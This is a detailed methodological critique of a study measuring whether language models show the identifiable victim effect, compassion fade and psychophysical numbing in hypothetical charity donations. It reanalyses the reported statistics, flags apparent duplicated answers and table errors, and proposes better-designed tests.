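A pooled average also depends on which models Raiyan included. When each model counts once, the mean d in the main table is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.19, just short of conventional significance. Dropping LLaMA 3 8B Base because of its unreadable answers raises the mean to 0.44 and makes it significant.

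### Fifty answers or five?

Fifty whole-dollar answers can average to any multiple of two cents. At temperature 0.7, thirteen of the models answered each appeal fifty times, and all 26 of their averages are multiples of 20 cents. This is what happens if a model gives the same sum every time it reads the same version, because the average then depends on only five numbers. (In the main text Raiyan mentions three rewordings of each appeal and in the appendix five, but these averages only fit five.)

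The effect sizes fit as well. At a temperature of 0.7, LLaMA 3 70B Instruct gave $5 to every named child and averaged $4.20 for the statistics, with a d of 1.143. If each version has one fixed answer, the five gifts for the statistics must have been three of $5 and two of $3 to produce those figures.

So this model's hundred answers contain about ten separate pieces of information. A test that treats all hundred as independent gives a t-statistic of 5.7 and a p-value below one in a million, while a test that compares five gifts with five gives a t of 1.6 and a p-value of about 0.14. Raiyan writes that repeated runs are replicates, not independent observations, but the published p-values match tests that treat every answer as independent.

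The two gifts of $3 also show how much the wording matters. All five statistical texts present the same facts, so rewording alone changed this model's donation by $2. That is about twice the average difference between its donations for a named child and for the statistics, which is 99 cents.

Repeated answers are normal at temperature zero but surprising at 0.7, most of all from LLaMA 3 70B Base, because base models tend to give varied replies. Its averages of $3.00 and $2.25 are consistent with one fixed answer to each of the four versions of each appeal.

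### Two models that reverse direction

GPT-5.2 has the most negative d in the main table and GPT-OSS-120B the second most positive, but for both models the effect reverses between temperatures 0 and 0.7. At 0, GPT-5.2 gave $4.20 to named children and $3.80 in response to the statistics, while at 0.7 it gave $3.00 and $4.00. GPT-OSS-120B gave $3.80 to named children and $4.20 in response to the statistics at 0, then $5.00 and $2.80 at 0.7.

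Their overall results are weighted toward the higher temperature, which has ten runs for every three at zero. Raiyan's budget determined that ratio, which has nothing to do with how people use the models. If both temperatures counted equally, GPT-5.2's preference for the statistics would shrink from 68 cents to 30 cents, and GPT-OSS-120B's preference for the named child would shrink from $1.60 to 90 cents.

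Raiyan suggests that GPT-5.2 learned competing objectives, helpfulness and utilitarian fairness, and that the temperature setting determines which one prevails. This is hard to reconcile with how temperature works, because changing the temperature does not change which answer is most likely. If GPT-OSS-120B gives a child $5 in ten runs out of ten at 0.7, then $5 is almost certainly its most likely answer and should come up at zero too. Yet its average gift to named children at zero was $3.80, so several of them must have received less than $5. The pattern isn't strictly impossible, because a model that reasons at length before answering could reach an unusual answer at temperature zero.

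A software error would explain more of the facts. The software may have drawn one reply per version at each temperature and reused it for the remaining runs. Every average would then be a multiple of 20 cents, a base model would look perfectly consistent, and the two temperatures could give different results by chance. Each reply includes a written explanation, so duplicates should be easy to find in the data Raiyan has released. If there are duplicates, the other nine experiments may well have the same problem.

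Six models gave more to the named child at both temperatures: Kimi K2.5, LLaMA 3 70B Instruct, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4. No model gave more in response to the statistics at both. This is fairly good evidence that some models favour the named-child appeal, but the evidence that any model reliably favours the statistical one is weak.

### What the donor's money will do

Both appeals follow a general line about relieving the food crisis, but only the appeal for the named child connects a gift to a definite result. In that version, any donation will go to Rokia, her life will be "changed for the better as a result of your financial gift", and the charity will feed her, educate her and provide basic medical care. The statistical version describes only failed rains, hunger and displaced people.

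A model that chose only by results, regardless of whether a victim has a name, might therefore still give Rokia more. The human experiment had the same weakness. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic conceded that people may give little in response to the statistics because a few dollars seem too small to make a difference to the problem. They replied that this could not easily explain why teaching people about the effect lowers gifts to Rokia. That reply doesn't work for the models, because the same lesson left their gifts to named children unchanged.

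Psychologists have measured the two influences separately in people. In the experiments reported in *Emotional reactions, perceived impact and perceived responsibility mediate the identifiable victim effect*, participants rated their feelings towards the victims, the impact of helping and their responsibility to help. Making the victims more identifiable mainly raised the emotional ratings, and sympathy accounted for the entire identifiable victim effect. Perceived impact instead explained the preference for helping a large proportion of those in need. Raiyan's rating questions cover sympathy and responsibility but not impact, so the same analysis isn't possible for the models.

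A better pair of prompts would describe the same benefit, for instance that $5 will feed one child for a week, but only one would name the child.

More fundamentally, it is unclear what the sums mean. Raiyan acknowledges that a model has no money to lose and that its answer might reflect a stable preference, a convention for sounding generous, or the range of amounts on offer. Claude Opus 4.6's 127 identical answers of $3 look more like a habit than a judgement about each appeal.

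### From a bare description to a full story

Experiment 9 comes closer to isolating identification because every version is about one victim. The donation now pays for medical treatment. The six descriptions become more detailed, starting with someone in need and adding the age (seven), the gender, the name Rokia, her home in Bamako, and finally a full story. In the story, Rokia has large brown eyes and two small braids. She used to help her mother carry water from the village well, and now weighs only 28 pounds.

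Adding the age raised the average gift by 38 cents, the largest single increase. Adding gender, name and home then lowered it to $3.27, and the full story raised it to $3.62, slightly below the peak. A straight line through the six levels explains 0.02 percent of the variation. Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue" and suggests that a child described by a list of attributes comes across as a data point until a story makes her seem like a person.

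If models responded to identity itself, adding a name should have raised giving, but it didn't. The two steps that did raise giving also changed how needy the victim seemed. According to the main text, the barest version mentions only "a person in need", so the next step may have changed the victim from an adult to a seven-year-old, though the appendix's barest version already mentions a child. The full story adds a dangerously low weight. Raiyan admits that age and gender may signal vulnerability, but the same objection applies to the story. Small and Loewenstein had warned in the human research that identifying a victim usually provides information about them, and that people may respond to that information. They used a draw from a bag to remove it, which none of the six descriptions does.

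The dip may not be real. It is a few tens of cents, averaged over 6,148 answers from sixteen models that all read the same few profiles. If the answers repeat the way they seem to in Experiment 1, far fewer than 6,148 are independent.

### Appalachia, Moldova and Mali

Experiment 10 has the largest pooled effects in the study. Its three named children are all seven years old, seriously ill and underweight. Emily lives in rural Appalachia, Katya in Moldova and Rokia in Mali. Each is paired with a statistical description of poor and sick children in the same region. The effect size (d) was 1.26 for the American victims, 1.14 for the Moldovan and 0.99 for the Malian, between four and six times the pooled effect in Experiment 1.

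The statistical texts probably account for much of that increase. The prompt invites the model to help with "the medical treatment described below". Emily's story describes a hospital and a treatment that her family can't afford, and her life is in danger without it. The Appalachian statistics mention 500,000 children without adequate healthcare and 50,000 with serious, treatable illnesses, but describe no treatment for the donor to pay for.

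Experiment 9 used the same request for money, and the full story brought in at most 38 cents more than the barest description of one victim. In Experiment 10, the story brought in more than the statistics did, by about $1.20 for Emily and $1.00 for Rokia. Most of this larger gap probably comes from comparing a patient with a region's health problems, and it might remain if the patient had no name.

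Raiyan designed the experiment to find out whether models favour Western victims. Models trained mostly on Western text might have absorbed such a preference, or later training for fairness might have removed it. The models showed a small preference when the victim was named, giving Emily $4.08 on average and the Malian Rokia $3.80. When given statistics instead, they donated almost the same amount for Appalachia ($2.88) as for Mali ($2.80).

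GPT-OSS-20B gave $4.53 to the near child and $2.76 to the far one. Averaged over the sixteen models, that $1.77 gap accounts for about 11 cents of the 28-cent average difference. The instruction-tuned LLaMA 3 models gave $5 wherever the child lived.

Need can't explain why the models favored Emily over Rokia. Emily weighs 35 pounds and Rokia weighs 28, and $5 probably buys more medical care in Mali than in the United States. Treating Emily as the nearer victim is also an assumption, because the prompt doesn't place the model in any country, although its use of dollars suggests the United States. The models gave less to named children who were farther away, whereas Kogut and colleagues' Israeli students gave less with distance only when the children were unnamed.

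### Newer models and later tests

Newer versions have replaced many of these models. Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8, which *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used in an experiment published in November. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had tested GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick by July. Neither study repeats the comparison between a named victim and statistics, so the numbers in the main table may not hold for the models people use now.

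The November experiment corrects one weakness of hypothetical donations, which is that the model gives up nothing by helping. While Opus 4.8 is working on a task that needs all of its remaining time, it receives a message from another AI agent, written at one of five levels of distress. It can reply or carry on working, so replying takes time from the task. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark from October, tests whether models can find biases in news articles, including the identifiable victim effect, but a model could pass that test and still show the effect itself by giving more to Rokia.

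Lukk's benchmark is the closest thing to a later donation test. It contains 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on appeals from the fundraising site GoFundMe. In one task, the model divides $10,000 among two to five claimants. All the claimants have names, so there are no statistical victims to compare them with, but the benchmark shows what models respond to within a personal appeal.

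When the requests differed only in names that signalled race or gender, most models split the money equally almost every time, but they did not when the requests differed in the cause of the need. Claimants whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff after weak sales, received $469 more on average than claimants whose own choice had caused it. Where the cause was something like alcoholism, claimants who mentioned a step towards recovery received $795 more than those who didn't. Names made more difference when the stories varied as well, but the average gap between white and other claimants was still only $121. This is consistent with Experiment 9, where the story raised giving and the name alone did not.

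Claude Opus 4.6 was tested in both studies. In Raiyan's experiment, where it had five dollars and saw one appeal at a time, it gave $3 to almost everybody. In Lukk's tasks, which included dividing $10,000, it was among the models that responded most strongly to the cause of the need, with an average effect of d = 1.3. Its nearly constant $3 is therefore poor evidence that it treats all victims alike. A choice between six whole-dollar amounts may be too coarse to show what the model would do with a larger budget.

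## From one victim to three million: tests that vary the number

Two of Raiyan's experiments change how many children need help. In Experiment 7, the average gift falls from $3.29 to $2.38 as the number rises from one to three million. Experiment 8 compares one child with eight, and when the appeal describes every child in full, the average gifts differ by less than half a cent. This second result need not show indifference to numbers, because a donor who counts every life equally could well give the same to one child as to eight. It is difficult, however, to find a good reason for giving less to three million children than to one.

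### From Amara to a full stadium

Experiment 7 opens like the Rokia test, then describes the need in one sentence. For a single victim, that sentence is about Amara, a six-year-old in Mali who faces severe hunger and may starve without help. For the larger numbers, it is about 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000 children. Every number has a plain version and one with a comparison, such as that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium.

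The fall from $3.29 to $2.38 is 28 percent, or about 14 cents for each tenfold increase in the number of children. Comparing only the smallest and largest numbers gives a d of about 1.0, a large effect, but the number of children explains just 6 percent of the variation across all 2,492 answers. Both can be true because most answers are about the numbers in between, and because some models give much more than others at any number.

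Raiyan finds that a logarithmic curve fits the gifts better than a straight line, which explains only 2 percent of the variation. A straight line is easy to beat here because 100,000 is only a thirtieth of the way to three million on an ordinary scale, so the line's slope depends almost entirely on the difference between gifts at three million and gifts at all the smaller numbers. Many other curves that drop early would also fit better than a straight line.

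The curve also slopes the wrong way for the hypothesis. Raiyan describes a numbed donor as one for whom each additional victim adds less concern than the one before. In the formula

gift = a + b × log₁₀(number of victims)

that requires b to be positive. For the models, b is about −0.14, so additional victims reduce the gift. This is compassion fade, a stronger and stranger result than numbing.

The number of victims explained 33 percent of the variation in gifts from LLaMA 3 70B, but none of the variation in gifts from Granite 3.3 8B or Qwen3 235B. Raiyan suggests that alignment training shapes the curve, but the three models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. Granite had given the $5 maximum in almost every answer in Experiment 1, so it may have done the same here.

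The stadium and similar comparisons raised gifts for 100,000 and three million children, but the decline remained. Campaigners have also tried to make large numbers concrete for people. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues mention a group that placed 38,000 pairs of shoes around the US Capitol, one for each person killed by gunshot in a year. They also describe an experiment in which changing the units was enough to make people's judgements of the size of wars almost proportional to the deaths. When people saw total deaths, their judgements followed a power curve with an exponent of 0.32, so a war with ten times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. When the same totals were given as deaths per day, the exponent was 0.99.

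The evidence for the models' decline may be weaker than the number of answers suggests. Raiyan probably used only one wording of each text, because sixteen models reading twelve texts thirteen times each would produce 2,496 answers, almost exactly the number collected. In Experiment 1, rewording alone changed one model's gift by $2. The models in that experiment also seem to have repeated themselves, giving one fixed answer per text at each temperature. If they did the same here, the 2,492 answers contain at most 384 separate pieces of information.

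Raiyan considers the curve stable because the average gift was nearly the same at temperature 0 ($2.84) as at 0.7 ($2.87), but similar averages don't show that the curve kept its shape. In Experiment 1, the overall averages were also nearly equal, at $3.48 and $3.46, while the gap between the named child and the statistics fell from 30 cents to 12.

### Amara's name goes when the number rises

Amara has a name and an age, which the ten children lack, so going from one child to ten removes the identification as well as adding nine victims. It also lowers the proportion of victims that a donor can hope to save from all of them to one in ten. Jenni and Loewenstein found that this proportion was the most important cause of the identifiable victim effect in people.

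The published averages show roughly how much of the fall the missing name could explain. If only the name mattered, all five larger groups would have received $2.38, and the average over the whole experiment would have been about $2.53 instead of the actual $2.86. Assuming that each number drew about as many answers as the others, the groups of 10 to 100,000 children received about $2.88 on average. So donations fell by roughly 40 cents from Amara to those groups, and the missing name may be responsible for that. They fell by another 50 cents from those groups to three million children, which the name can't explain because all of these children are anonymous. The proportion could still explain it, since one child is a far smaller share of three million than of ten.

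### One patient or eight

Experiment 8 avoids part of this problem by varying number and identification separately, as Kogut and Ritov did. The donation now goes towards medical treatment for one child or eight children in danger from severe malnutrition and a treatable illness. The level of detail also varies: nothing about the children, their ages, their ages and names, or a full description. The full description of the group gives each child a line or two. For example, Moussa is tall for his age and loved football, and Fatou has a gap-toothed smile and likes to sing.

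| | No details | Full description | Increase | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child | $3.33 | $3.598 | 27 cents | 0.25 |
| Eight children | $3.13 | $3.594 | 46 cents | 0.38 |

In Kogut and Ritov's original experiments, identification raised giving for one child but not for eight. In the models, it raised giving for both, and slightly more for the group. Raiyan accurately describes this as the opposite of the singularity effect, but it is not strong evidence that models differ from people, because in the largest replication people, like the models, offered about the same to one identified child as to eight.

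The increase may also be larger for groups because their description is longer. The full description of one child is about 90 words, and the description of eight is about 240. Each child in the group is described in less detail than Rokia is alone, but the whole appeal contains far more affecting detail, so comparing 0.38 with 0.25 doesn't isolate the effect of presenting a group instead of an individual.

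The two gifts after a full description, $3.598 and $3.594, are practically equal. The test statistic Raiyan reports implies a margin of error of about ten cents either way, and a wider one if answers repeat. Raiyan calls the result "perfect quantity neglect" and concludes that a rich story overrides sensitivity to numbers. The other column of the table doesn't support that conclusion, because without any details, models gave eight children 20 cents *less* than one child. The description therefore removed a bias against the group rather than overriding a tendency to give more to larger groups.

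That 20-cent difference is the study's best evidence that some models give less as numbers rise, because neither the one child nor the eight were named. The effect is small (d ≈ 0.2).

### What a $5 budget can reveal

Neither experiment could have shown a proportional response. A model that gives one patient $3.33 would need more than $26 to give eight patients eight times as much.

The $5 limit also hides much weaker responses to the number of victims. Suppose concern grows as a power of that number, as on Slovic's curve. With an exponent of 0.5, which is already severe numbing, a model that gives $3.33 to one patient would give $9.42 to eight if there were no limit. The highest exponent that fits within $5 is about 0.2 for eight patients. For three million children, starting from the $3.29 that Amara received, it is less than 0.03. Any response from severe numbing to exact proportionality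 would therefore produce the same answer, $5. In Marks and Vollberg's tests, models rated how winning or losing money would feel. When a model judged each outcome alone, its ratings barely grew with the amount, but they still followed exponents of up to 0.37, which is above both of these maximums.

A budget this small also makes a fall more likely than a rise. An average of $3.29 can rise by at most $1.71 but fall by as much as $3.29, and a model that already gives Amara the full $5 can't give more when the number of victims grows. Any variation in that model's answers, whatever the cause, therefore adds to the decline.

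The human experiments on compassion fade also limited how much people could donate, but the limit left more room for donations to increase. Västfjäll and colleagues gave Swedish students 70 crowns, and those who read about one child donated 24.5 on average. Students who read about two children could have given twice that and still had money left, but they gave 21.5 on average.

### Why flat giving can be right

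A larger budget would not settle how much a model ought to give, because the appeals never specify what a dollar achieves. If a dollar does as much good in a huge crisis as in a small one, as with the $5 gifts to the village and the region, a donor can reasonably give the same amount however many victims there are. Experiment 8 also omits what treatment costs and how the hospital would divide the money among eight patients.

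Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, who introduced the idea of psychophysical numbing, would agree with this donor. They argue that an intervention's value should depend on how many lives it can save, not on the size of the population those lives come from. By that standard, Granite and Qwen3 passed Experiment 7, though Raiyan describes them as showing "total scale neglect".

Experiment 7 has an odder problem, because its opening says donations will relieve a food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia, but Amara and the other children live in Mali, in West Africa. The Rokia appeal avoids this mismatch by stating that the money will go to Rokia, but the sentence about Amara doesn't say the money will go to her. On a literal reading, the gift helps none of the children described, so their number is irrelevant.

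Giving less as the number rises is harder to defend. If the goal is to do the most good with each dollar, three million hungry children are at least as good a cause as one. They may be a better cause, because a single child soon has enough food, and other donors may already have paid for it, whereas a crisis on that scale can use any amount. If the size of a disaster matters in itself, the gift should increase with the number of victims.

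The best argument for giving less when there are more victims is that $5 seems to achieve less in a larger crisis, but it is a poor argument, because feeding one child among millions does that child as much good as feeding Amara does her. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* likewise treats sensitivity to the proportion of victims helped as a departure from rational judgement, citing the psychologist Jonathan Baron. People do have the impression that their donation achieves less when there are more victims. Västfjäll and colleagues asked students to rate from 1 to 5 how likely their donation was to make a real difference, and the average was 4.4 for one child and 4.1 for two. How positive the students felt about donating accounted for the lower gifts to two children, but this rating did not.

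### Numbing, fade and the two model experiments

The human studies that Raiyan cites as precedents held different things constant.

| Experiment | Number in need | Number helped | Who is identified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, people | 11,000 or 250,000 | 4,500 in both camps | Nobody | Preference for the smaller camp |
| Västfjäll and colleagues, people | 1, 2 or 8 | All of them, by an unstated amount | Everybody | Gifts fell |
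| Experiment 7, models | 1 to 3,000,000 | Not stated | Only the single child | Gifts fell |
| Experiment 8, no details | 1 or 8 | Not stated | Nobody | Gifts fell by 20 cents |
| Experiment 8, full description | 1 or 8 | Not stated | Everybody | No change |

In a test of psychophysical numbing, participants have to know how many lives will be saved and believe it. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues checked this in their second study and found that only 60 percent of the students understood that the water plane would save about as many people in either camp. Another 17 percent thought it would save substantially more in the small camp, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis because they had an ordinary reason to prefer that camp. Experiment 7 doesn't specify the number saved or check what the models assumed about it. A model's gifts may therefore fall as the number of victims rises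 because of numbing, or because of a questionable belief that $5 does less good in a larger crisis.

The last row of the table is the nearest equivalent to a test of compassion fade. In the experiments by Västfjäll and colleagues, every child had a name and a photograph whether there was one child or eight, so only the number changed. The models showed no fade under the conditions closest to these, but they did when all the children were anonymous and when the single child was named but the children in the group were not.

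People also seem to respond to how victims are grouped. In a hypothetical version of the same experiment, students offered 31.8 crowns to one child and 20.0 to eight unrelated children, but 32.1 to eight children from one family. Västfjäll and colleagues think that people see a family as a single unit. Each condition had only about 26 students, but a test of a model could easily include the family condition. If the model's gifts also fell for eight unrelated children and returned to the one-child level for a family, the model would be reacting more to how the appeal groups the victims than to how many there are.

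### Stating the price and the number saved

A better test would state what the money achieves and vary the price. Economists already estimate the value of public goods this way, because goods like clean rivers have no market price. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) gave six models a published survey about water quality in American river basins. Each model advised a household with a stated income and voted yes or no on a policy at annual taxes from $20 to $3,000. The tax at which yes votes drop below half gives the model's estimate of what the policy is worth to the household.

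Such a test cannot measure every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, including at $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000. A model that approves everything looks indifferent to the size of the benefit, as does one that always gives $5, but here the range of prices makes the reason clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price in some cases, yet in five of eight comparisons they valued improving a whole region less than improving the local watershed inside it. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison that could be scored.

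As in the human surveys, a small increase in value is enough to pass. For one type of improvement, both of the newest models' valuations were about 27 percent higher for the whole region than for the local watershed, though the region is roughly 25 times larger. A household has good reasons to care most about its own river, but those reasons don't apply to an adviser deciding how many children to save.

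Alexander and Kling also point out that limited attention or unusual preferences might explain why a person offers less for more, but an adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers strictly more has made a mistake.

A test about lives could ask a model whether a foundation with $100 million should fund a programme that costs $50,000 and will save a stated number of children from a disease that threatens 200. The number saved would vary between prompts while the cost stayed the same, and the result would be the smallest number for which at least half of the answers are yes. The researchers would then raise the number at risk to 20,000, and after that the cost to $500,000.

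Suppose the first threshold is ten children. The table shows what the thresholds would then be for three kinds of adviser, assuming each dollar matters equally to such a rich foundation.

| Cost | Children at risk | Every life counts equally | Value grows as the square root of lives saved | Only the proportion saved counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 200 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $50,000 | 20,000 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
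| $500,000 | 20,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Comparing the first two rows tests psychophysical numbing, because only the number at risk changes. Comparing the last two tests whether value rises in proportion to the number saved. When the cost goes up tenfold, an adviser who counts lives equally would need 100 lives saved instead of 10 to justify it. An adviser whose valuation follows the square root of the number saved would need 1,000, because the square root of 1,000 is ten times the square root of 10. A model in between would have a threshold between 100 and 1,000, so the design measures how strong the insensitivity is, which a capped gift can't do.

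The third study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues is a human precedent for the first comparison. Participants said how many lives a $10 million treatment must save. Sixty-five percent set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people, and their median answer rose from 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year to 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. When the researchers instead stated how many lives each of three treatments would save and asked people to rank them, most ranked the one that saved the most lives first.

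The question format may also affect the answers. In an earlier round of the water survey, Alexander and Kling asked directly for the highest acceptable tax. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it later voted yes at $3,000 every time. They also always listed "No" before "Yes" and plan to test the reverse order. A study of lives should swap the options, ask for the minimum number both directly and through votes, and use many wordings of each case.

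Researchers can then vary identification separately. Half of the prompts would name and describe one of the children the programme will save, with the cost and both numbers unchanged. If the threshold fell from ten children to six, the description would affect the model's choice as much as saving four more children.

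## What reasoning, priming and warnings did to the donations

In four of the experiments, Raiyan kept the Rokia and food-crisis appeals and added text that might change how the model thinks: an instruction to reason, some arithmetic or questions about feelings, or a lesson about the identifiable victim effect. These experiments test a prediction from dual-process theory, which divides human thought into a fast, emotional kind and a slow, deliberate kind. If fast thinking favours Rokia, encouraging slow thinking should shrink the gap between donations to her and donations in response to the statistics.

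The gap often grew in the models. Telling them to think step by step raised the effect from d = 0.15 to 0.41, and the lesson also widened the gap. The effect came close to zero only after the arithmetic and when they were told to reason about lives saved per dollar.

### Three instructions to reason

Experiment 6 collected 8,238 answers. A quarter of the prompts had no reasoning instruction, and the rest included an instruction to think step by step about specific topics. The "standard" instruction listed the situation, the impact of the donation, how many people could be helped and "the most effective use of charitable dollars". The empathetic one listed how the victims feel, what they suffer each day and how the gift would change their lives. The utilitarian one listed lives saved per dollar, marginal utility, cost-effectiveness and total welfare.

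| Instruction | Named child | Statistics | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | +17 cents | 0.15 |
| Standard, step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | +42 cents | 0.41 |
| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 | +29 cents | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −8 cents | −0.05 |

Under the standard instruction, the gap in cents also grew about two and a half times, so the increase isn't just an artifact of using Cohen's d. This increase is odd because half of the instruction was about numbers and effectiveness, which ought to favour millions of hungry people over one.

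The two appeals suggest an explanation that doesn't involve emotion. Only Rokia's appeal connects a gift to a definite result, so a model considering "the impact of your donation" can identify one there but not in the statistical food-crisis appeal. That would explain why the instruction increased gifts to Rokia by 26 cents but gifts for the statistical appeal by only one cent.

The utilitarian instruction closed the gap mainly by raising gifts for the statistics, by 40 cents, while Rokia's gifts also rose by 15. Raiyan had predicted "calculated callousness", meaning that the standard and utilitarian instructions would lower gifts to the named child. None of the three instructions did so on average. (The published test of whether the instructions changed the gap covers only 7,199 answers. The missing 1,039 are almost exactly what two of the sixteen models would supply.)

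People who deliberate seem to behave differently. In *Thinking, good and bad?*, Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022) asked 245 students in Israel and 655 people in Sweden to pledge part of a raffle prize worth about $30 to either one sick child or eight. Every child had a name, an age and a photograph. Some participants first read instructions to consider the decision well and rely only on rational considerations. Others rated how much weight to give their empathy, the number of children, the scope of the problem and their identification with the case.

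Without these instructions, the Israeli students pledged an average of 65 shekels to the single child and 39 to the eight. With them, the averages were 47 and 52, so the preference for one child disappeared. The Swedish pledges moved in the same directions, but those changes could easily be chance. Moche and colleagues stress that deliberation lowered pledges to the single child without reliably raising pledges to the group. In Israel, however, pledges to the group rose by 13 shekels, not much less than the 18-shekel fall for the single child, and the rise narrowly missed statistical significance.

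This experiment compared one child with eight, so it isn't an exact counterpart to the Rokia test. Still, the rating task and Raiyan's standard instruction both drew attention to the number of people involved, and the preference for one victim shrank in people but grew in models. The human result is uncertain because the largest replication of the singularity effect did not find it.

### Did the models reason before they gave?

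Raiyan attributes the increase to "emotional scaffolding", in which each sentence of reasoning builds on the sympathy in the one before, leading the model to donate more. Raiyan acknowledges that nobody has yet checked this explanation against the reasoning the models wrote.

The answer format makes it doubtful that most models wrote any reasoning before stating a donation, because the prompt requires the donation on the first line and the reasoning on the last. If a model follows this format, its written reasoning comes too late to affect the amount. Some models may have reasoned above the first line, and those trained to reason probably did so without showing it. Unless many did, Experiment 6 is closer to a test of how mentioning impact, suffering or cost-effectiveness in a prompt affects donations than a test of reasoning.

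The averages don't fit the emotional explanation well either. If sympathy were compounding, the gap should have been largest under the instruction to dwell on suffering, but it was largest under the standard instruction. The $5 limit may have held down gifts to Rokia under the empathetic instruction. That instruction also asked the model to imagine the anonymous victims' daily lives, which supplied some of what their appeal lacked, and gifts to them rose by 39 cents.

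Reasoning can also enlarge a bias that has no emotional content. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt, in four small models. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the estimate from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and increased it substantially in two others. In Qwen 3 8B the bias changed direction and became larger, from 0.31 to −1.14.

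Reading the models' reasoning would help, but it might not establish what caused their donations. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) classified 27,308 chains of reasoning from five models on tests of gender bias. Openly biased statements were only one of several patterns that accompanied biased answers, and some logically correct chains still led to a biased answer. Likewise, if a model wrote a sorrowful paragraph before giving $5 to Rokia, that would be weak evidence that sorrow caused the gift.

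### Arithmetic and feelings

In Experiment 5, the appeal followed five questions, which were either arithmetic problems, as in the 2007 study, or requests for one-word feelings about things such as a baby, a newborn kitten and a reunion with a loved one. Raiyan gives the average donations for the named child. The table's averages for the statistics are estimates based on the overall average and the reported effect size, and its last row comes from Experiment 6.

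| Questions before the appeal | Named child | Statistics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | $3.35 | about $2.86 | about 49 cents |
| Arithmetic | $2.84 | about $2.76 | about 8 cents |
| None (Experiment 6) | $3.00 | $2.83 | 17 cents |

The models resemble the people in *Sympathy and callousness* more closely in this experiment than in the other three. In both groups, the type of question clearly affected gifts for Rokia but had little effect on gifts for statistical victims. The effect on gifts for Rokia was smaller in the models, at 51 cents compared with $1.15 in people.

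Raiyan reports in a summary table that arithmetic reduced the effect from 0.51 to 0.08, or by 84 percent. But 0.51 is the difference between what the feeling and arithmetic groups gave to Rokia, the named child, not the gap between gifts to her and gifts to the statistics. The mistake barely changes the size of the reduction, because that gap was about 49 cents after the feeling questions. The larger problem is that Experiment 5, like the human study, had no group that skipped the questions, so the table compares arithmetic with a group whose gifts the feeling questions had probably increased. Compared with the plain prompts in Experiment 6, arithmetic cut the gap by about half, from 17 cents to 8, and the feeling questions nearly tripled it.

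It is also unclear whether the models did the exercises, since the required response format has no place for the answers. If they only read the questions, words like "baby" and "kitten" may have made a warm, generous reply more likely. Questions about anger or boredom would have shown whether any talk of feelings has this effect.

### A lesson about the effect

In Experiment 2, half of the prompts included the lesson from the first 2007 study, almost word for word. The lesson left the average gift to the named child unchanged, at about $2.98. The average gift to people described by statistics fell from about $2.63 to $2.45, so the gap grew from 36 cents to 54.

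This pattern is the reverse of the human result, in which the lesson lowered gifts to Rokia and barely changed gifts made in response to statistics. Raiyan writes that it closely replicates the human result, but the two share only a fall in total giving. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, responded as people had, giving the named child less (d = −0.59) without giving less in response to statistics.

The summary table has a more serious error here. It shows the lesson shrinking the effect from 0.35 to 0.19, but dividing the gaps by the spread of the answers gives an increase from roughly 0.37 to 0.56. The 0.19 matches the size of the fall in gifts for the statistics (d = −0.19), which Raiyan seems to have entered as the effect that remained after the lesson.

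After the main questions, Raiyan asked the model whether it was aware of "the identifiable victim effect" and whether that awareness had influenced its response. Raiyan reports that 94.5 percent of models identified and defined the effect correctly, but this must be a share of answers, since 94.5 percent of sixteen models isn't a whole number. The test was also easy, because the question named the effect and didn't ask for a definition. Raiyan uses the term "bias blind spot" for models knowing about the effect without changing their behaviour.

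The model may have given less for the statistics after the lesson simply because it was following its instructions, rather than because it failed to correct itself. In all four experiments, the prompt told the model to answer "naturally and honestly as a person would". The lesson then explained that people typically react strongly to individuals and weakly to statistics. Repeating the experiment without the human role would test this explanation.

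Experiment 3 compared three wordings of the lesson. The identifiable victim effect was 0.35 when the lesson emphasised that people react more to specific victims, and 0.30 when it emphasised that they react less to statistics. Both wordings come from the second human study, where the choice between them made no significant difference. A new third wording described the preference for specific victims as irrational and instructed the model to be consistent and to put resources "where they can do the most good". Models gave more overall after reading it, but the effect was still 0.27 and did not differ significantly between the three wordings (p = 0.66).

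This persistence is understandable. A model shown only Rokia's appeal has no figure for what it would have given to the food crisis, so it can't make the two donations consistent. It may also reason that money does the most good where the appeal describes a definite benefit, which again favours Rokia.

Another doubt is that the lesson in Experiment 2 and the first wording in Experiment 3 are nearly identical, yet the effect was about 0.56 in Experiment 2 and 0.35 in Experiment 3. The effects without a lesson differed by a similar amount, at about 0.37 in Experiment 2 and 0.15 in Experiment 6. The obvious difference is that only Experiment 2 included the awareness question.

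| | No awareness question | Awareness question |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 0.15 (Experiment 6) | about 0.37 (Experiment 2) |
| Lesson | 0.35 (Experiment 3, first wording) | about 0.56 (Experiment 2) |

If the models read the question before choosing how much to donate, merely naming the effect increased it by about as much as the lesson did. But Raiyan's appendix places the question after the main response, so it may have been sent in a separate, later message. In that case, the question cannot have influenced the donations, and nearly identical prompts produced results that differ by as much as the change attributed to the lesson.

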